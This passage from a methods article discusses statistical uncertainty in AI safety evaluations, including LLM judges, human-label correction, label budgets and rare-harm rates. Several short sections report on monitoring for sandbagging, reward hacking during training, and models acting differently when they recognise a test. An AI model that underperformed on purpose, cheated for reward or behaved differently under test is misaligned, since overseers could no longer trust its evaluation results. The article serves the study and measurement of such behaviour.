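Policies trained with a more accurate judge can even turn out worse. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained LLM judges of creative writing and used them to train policies. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate at every size than judges that answered directly, but policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight settings. In a separate test, a policy trained with a reasoning judge that had 79.2% accuracy was better than one trained with a later version of the same judge that had 82.3%.

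This study measured the policies' quality with a larger "gold" judge, which had also labelled the smaller judges' training data. The gold judge came from the same model family and answered directly, so it may share errors with the direct judges in particular. Raychev and colleagues also had another judge from that family compare policies from two of the settings. The policies trained with direct judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is compatible with no difference.

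Human votes are a better test. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B, then collected 12,190 votes on the results in Chatbot Arena. Five versions scored higher than the original model's 1178, and the best reached 1216. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, so training on those rewards had no visible benefit.

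Accuracy on individual comparisons was the best predictor of these scores. A reward model's ability to rank existing language models had almost no correlation with them. For example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 existing models on hard prompts better than any other reward model did, with a rank correlation of 0.95 with human votes, but the policy trained on it scored only 1173. A reward model that is good at comparing existing models can therefore still be a poor guide to the quality of a policy trained on it.

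A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category, such as mathematics or coding, predicted the results better than its average accuracy. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any one area. The best of the many measures they tried had a correlation of 0.80, but with nine reward models the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.96. The 0.80 is also probably too high, because selecting the highest of many correlations inflates it, just as selecting the highest-scoring of N responses inflates a best-of-N score.

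## What should an alignment evaluation report about its uncertainty?

A safety score's margin of error is useful only if readers know which errors it covers. Even detailed reports from AI developers can leave this unclear.

### What a current system card reports

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. The table gives some results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. These results are for models used without a system prompt.

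| Model | Harmful requests handled harmlessly | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% ± 0.73% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% ± 0.16% | 0.09% ± 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% ± 0.15% | 0.59% ± 0.05% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% ± 0.21% | 0.01% ± 0.01% |

The captions don't specify whether the margins cover the choice of prompts, repeated runs or the grader's errors. Some chart captions in the card identify the error bars as 95% confidence intervals, but don't specify the source of variation either.

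Rates of exactly 0% or 100% have a margin of error of zero. But if none of n independent responses fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a perfect score on 1,000 responses is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. Rates close to 100% can have margins that extend above 100%, as with Fable 5.1's harmless rate of 99.90% ± 0.15% on child-safety requests. Lee and colleagues avoid zero-width margins by adding a few imaginary passes and failures to each count before calculating the interval.

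Fable 5.1 scored 1.7 points below Opus 5 on harmful requests, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. It tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical details. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and its grader flagged many of these responses even though they discouraged drug use. Reviewers with a different standard might accept many of them, and a margin of ±0.73% for sampling error would not account for that disagreement.

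Miller's framework (Section 1) assumes the grades are true, which is reasonable for a multiple-choice exam with an answer key but less reasonable for a judgement about harm.

In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions, and a third model scores the results on several dozen qualities. Anthropic advises readers to use these scores mainly to compare models, because the absolute scores depend on which scenarios the audit includes.

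### A worked report

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model, A, is at least as harmless as its current model, B. It counts a response as harmless if at least two of three trained reviewers would accept it under a written policy. The prompts are a random sample of last month's sensitive requests. The true answer could change with different reviewers, another policy or another month, so the report should state all three beside the score.

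Models A and B answer the same 10,000 prompts. An LLM judge passes 85% of A's answers and 82% of B's, and it gives the two models different verdicts on 19% of prompts. The standard 95% confidence interval for A's lead is 3.0 ± 0.85 percentage points.

The reviewers then label both models' answers to another 400 prompts from the same population. The judge made 38 mistakes on A's answers and 32 on B's. On 23 prompts it made the same mistake about both answers, and these mistakes cancel in the comparison. Of the other 24 mistakes, 14 favoured A and 10 favoured B, so the judge overstated A's lead by 4/400, or 1.0 point. The company subtracts this average error, as in Section 6.

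| Quantity | Value in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A's lead according to the judge | 3.0 |
| Estimated judge error in A's favour | 1.0 |
| Corrected lead | 2.0 |
| 95% margin from second-step error | ±0.85 |
| 95% margin from first-step error | ±2.40 |
| Combined 95% interval | −0.5 to 4.5 |

The two sources of error are independent, so the combined margin is √(0.85² + 2.40²) ≈ 2.5. The corrected interval doesn't show which model is safer, although A looked clearly safer on the raw scores. The judge was still useful, because the human labels alone would have given a margin of about ±4.3.

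The report should also give the judge's average error on each model. Here the judge overscored A by 1.5 ± 3.0 points and B by 0.5 ± 2.8 points. Neither error is significantly different from zero, so a company that used the audit only as a pass-or-fail test would have kept the raw lead of 3.0 ± 0.85.

Next, the company repeats the calculation with a judge from another developer. Suppose the new judge gives a raw lead of 0.5 points and a corrected lead of 1.6. The raw results depend heavily on the judge, while the corrected results are close because both rely on the same human labels. A second judge from the same model family would be a weaker check. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a review on the forum LessWrong, notes that the evaluators in that card mostly came from one family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

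Finally, the report lists what the interval leaves out. The interval doesn't cover reviewers' consistent mistakes or changes in what users ask. It also doesn't account for models behaving differently when they recognise a test, a problem that the Opus 4.8 card underestimates, according to the LessWrong review. Anthropic ran its harmlessness tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so those scores apply to the model rather than the whole product.

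### Dividing the budget

The company could make the interval narrower by judging more responses or by paying for more labels. Let n be the number of judged prompts and m the number of labelled ones. The variance of the corrected lead is

a/n + b/m,

where a is the variance of the judge's paired difference and b is the variance of its error in that difference. In the example, a is 0.189 and b is 0.060.

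Let c_S be the cost of judging one prompt's two answers and c_Y the cost of labelling them. Another dollar spent on judging buys 1/c_S prompts and reduces the variance by about a/(c_S n²). The same dollar spent on labels reduces it by about b/(c_Y m²). If one of these reductions were larger, the company could gain by moving money to it, so at the best split they are equal. Solving for the ratio gives the square-root rule of Landesberg and Narayan (Section 7):

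m/n = √[(c_S/c_Y) × (b/a)].

Suppose judging costs $0.02 per prompt and labelling costs $6. The best ratio is then √(0.0033 × 0.317) = 0.032, or about one labelled prompt for every 31 judged ones. The table shows what different splits of a $2,600 budget would achieve.

| Prompts judged | Prompts labelled | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | ±4.8 |
| 40,000 | 300 | ±2.8 |
| 12,100 | 393 | ±2.5 |
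| 2,500 | 425 | ±2.9 |

The company's original split, 10,000 judged and 400 labelled, also costs $2,600 and is almost as good as the best one. An evaluator therefore needs only rough estimates of a and b, which a small pilot can provide.

Landesberg and Narayan also give a quick check for an evaluation already under way. When the budget is split optimally, the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the spending. In their Chatbot Arena experiment, labels on 5% of the responses took 44% of the money but accounted for about 90% of the variance, so the experiment had too few labels.

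If several policies share one set of labels, each prompt needs more judge calls but no more labelling. The best ratio of labels to prompts then rises with the square root of the number of policies, so for five policies it is 2.2 times the ratio for one. Sharing labels reduces the labelling needed only if transport holds (Section 7), and the reduction disappears if every policy needs its own labels.

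### Rare harms

Suppose 0.1% of a model's responses are harmful. A judge catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless responses. Out of 100,000 responses, it flags 90 harmful and 999 harmless ones. The share of responses flagged is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate of harmful responses, and only 8% of the flagged responses are harmful.

Correcting the rate for the judge's errors requires a very precise estimate of its false-alarm rate. If the evaluator estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.9% when it is actually 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, twice the true rate. An estimate of 1.1% would make the corrected rate negative. By the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use, a margin of ±0.05 percentage points on the corrected rate would take about 190,000 human labels on harmless responses.

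It takes far fewer labels to have people review every flagged response. They would read 1,089 responses and find the 90 harmful ones, which gives a rate of flagged harm between about 0.07% and 0.11%. To estimate an upper limit on the harm that the judge missed, they could also read 3,000 random unflagged responses. If none were harmful, that limit would be about 0.1%, and total harm would be at most about 0.2%. Both reviews together would take around 4,100 labels instead of 190,000.

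Anthropic used a similar two-stage check for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, and a researcher followed up on those it flagged. Even if the grader missed no sandbagging and every flag was a false alarm, a sample of 1,000 could only put an upper bound of about 0.3% on the sandbagging rate.

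Some behaviours are too rare for a test of practical size to detect reliably. If a behaviour occurs in one session out of 10,000, there is a 66% chance that it won't appear in an audit of 4,100 sessions. Anthropic accepts this as an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations.

False alarms can also distort comparisons between low rates. Anthropic used a judge model to find training episodes in which a model gained reward by cheating. In one group of coding tasks, the rate was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models. If false alarms made up 0.05 percentage points of every rate, removing them would not change the differences between models, but the lowest earlier rate would be about seven times Mythos 5.1's rate instead of twice.

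### When the judge changes

According to captions in Anthropic's card, older models' scores differ from those in previous cards because of "routine evaluation updates". Readers can compare models within one card, but a change in scores between cards may come from the test rather than the model. The printed margins don't measure how much updates to the test change the scores.

The simplest precaution is to record the exact version of the judge and its instructions, and to rescore both models whenever either changes. Landesberg and Narayan also suggest having every version of the judge score a fixed anchor set of responses. They compare how the old and new versions rank these responses.

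A ranking check would miss a new version of the judge that is more lenient towards everything. If the old version passes 82% of the anchor responses and the new one passes 86%, a model scored by the new version would get about 4 points more than a similar model scored by the old one. The evaluator should therefore compare average scores as well.

Human labels remain usable when the judge changes, because the reviewers' verdicts don't depend on it. In the worked example, the company would run the new judge on the 400 labelled prompts, recalculate its average error and use that to correct the new scores. The company would need fresh labels only if the models, the prompts or the reviewers' policy had changed too.

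### Checking labels as they arrive

Reviewers often work through labels over several weeks, which makes it tempting to stop as soon as the result looks clear. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for this kind of early stopping. If two models are equally good and the evaluator checks the interval at ten evenly spaced points, at least one check will show a significant difference about 19% of the time.

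A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that have a 95% chance of all containing the true value, so the evaluator can check the results as often as they like and stop once the interval is narrow enough. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs one from LLM judgements and a limited number of human labels.

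The method can be understood as a series of bets against each possible value of the average human label. Suppose the judges' verdicts suggest a 70% chance that people would accept a response, and the method sends it for labelling with probability 0.25. When testing whether the true average is 0.5, the method gives the response a score of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 if it is unlabelled. If it is labelled, the method adds a correction of (label − 0.7)/0.25, so the score is 1.4 if people accept the response and −2.6 if they reject it.

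An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and multiplies it by 1 + β × score after each response, where β is a small stake. With β = 0.1, the factor is 1.02 for the unlabelled response, 1.14 for an accepted one and 0.74 for a rejected one. If the tested value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The 95% interval contains every tested value for which the gambler has less than $20. The full method spreads the money over several stakes and uses past labels to adjust how it uses the predictions. Its guarantee holds even if the judges are biased, because it relies on the random selection of responses for labelling.

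The method labels a response more often when people's verdict on it is harder to predict. For example, a response with a 50% chance of acceptance is 1.7 times as likely to get a label as one with a 90% chance. In simulations, the method needed about 10% fewer labels than random selection to reach an interval 0.06 wide. Choosing responses on which the judges disagreed was markedly worse than random selection, because judges can disagree about a response even when people's verdict on it is predictable.

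Gao, Hu and colleagues also tested the method on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. There they estimated how often one LLM judge agreed with people (about 62% of the time), rather than the value of a policy. The method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. It needed about 1,970 to reach an interval 0.07 wide.

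An evaluator who wants to be able to stop at any time needs more labels for an interval of the same width. By the standard formula, an evaluator who fixed the number of labels in advance and ignored the LLM judges would need only about 360 random labels for an interval 0.10 wide. In the simulations, with a budget of about 2,000 labels, the anytime-valid interval was 0.054 wide and the fixed-time one was 0.034. A confidence sequence suits continuous monitoring, but a single comparison before release usually needs fewer labels if the evaluator sets the number beforehand.

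The method also assumes that the population stays the same and that human labels contain no errors. If the company updates its model partway through, the evaluator has to start a new sequence.

### When no trusted label exists

People can't reliably judge everything a capable model produces. Suppose models A and B write changes to a large program, and reviewers approve 95% of the sound changes. They catch 60% of B's flawed changes but only 40% of A's, because A's flaws are harder to see. If 76% of A's changes and 80% of B's are sound, reviewers approve about 87% of A's and 84% of B's, which ranks the models in the wrong order. Using these approvals as labels to correct a judge would make that order look more certain.

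An objective outcome, such as whether a program passes its unit tests, is the best substitute for human judgment. Tests can miss flaws too, but an evaluator can often add more tests or wait to see whether the program fails in use.

An evaluator can also plant known flaws and measure how many the reviewers catch. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the estimated catch rate should be a range. If reviewers could catch anywhere from 40% to 60% of each model's flaws, their approval rates would be compatible with 76% to 85% of A's changes being sound, and 69% to 80% of B's. These ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't say which model is better. More reviews would not narrow them, because the remaining uncertainty is about how well people detect flaws.

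Evaluators can also define the target as the verdict of a named, stronger model, as Landesberg and Narayan did with GPT-5. The interval can then be valid for that model's verdicts, but it provides no evidence that those verdicts match the quality people care about.

Sometimes the correct label is unclear. Anthropic found that its classifiers often could not determine whether an action in a complex computer task was reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how the task is scored. In such cases, a more precise definition may help more than additional labels. Until there is one, the evaluator can report the rate of the behavior under both a strict and a lenient definition.

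### The case against reporting everything

Including first-step error in every interval would be expensive. In the worked example, labels took $2,400 of the $2,600 budget. If the true lead is 2.0 points, a design with an 80% chance of finding a significant difference would cost about $8,600. A company that wanted the original 400 labelled prompts for each of 30 qualities could pay $72,000 to compare two models. Teams that test new versions every day can't do this each time.

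An evaluation should include the judge's error in its interval, even though the result may often be too wide to act on, because leaving the error out narrows the interval without adding any information about the models. For example, a manager may feel no wiser after learning that A is somewhere between 0.5 points worse and 4.5 points better than B, but omitting the judge's error would not help them compare the two.

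Many decisions don't require a precise estimate. Suppose the company decided before the evaluation to release A if the interval ruled out A being more than 1 point less harmless than B. The lower end of the interval is −0.5, so A meets the rule even though the evaluation hasn't shown which model is more harmless. The company has to set the limit in advance because otherwise it could choose one that the result already meets.

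For a quick check during development, a team can report the raw scores along with the judge error that would reverse their order. In the example, the judge would have to favour A by more than 3.0 points. The error estimated from the 400 labels is 1.0 ± 2.4 points, so a reversal is still possible. An error of that size could not reverse a raw lead of 10 points, so the team could act on such a lead without buying more labels.

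When too many scores fall outside the labelled range for an evaluator to report absolute values (Section 7), Landesberg and Narayan recommend reporting only the ranking, with cautious intervals, and collecting labels where they are missing. The judge's bias may differ between policies, so a report of the ranking alone still needs a limit on that difference, either from labels on both policies or from an openly stated assumption.
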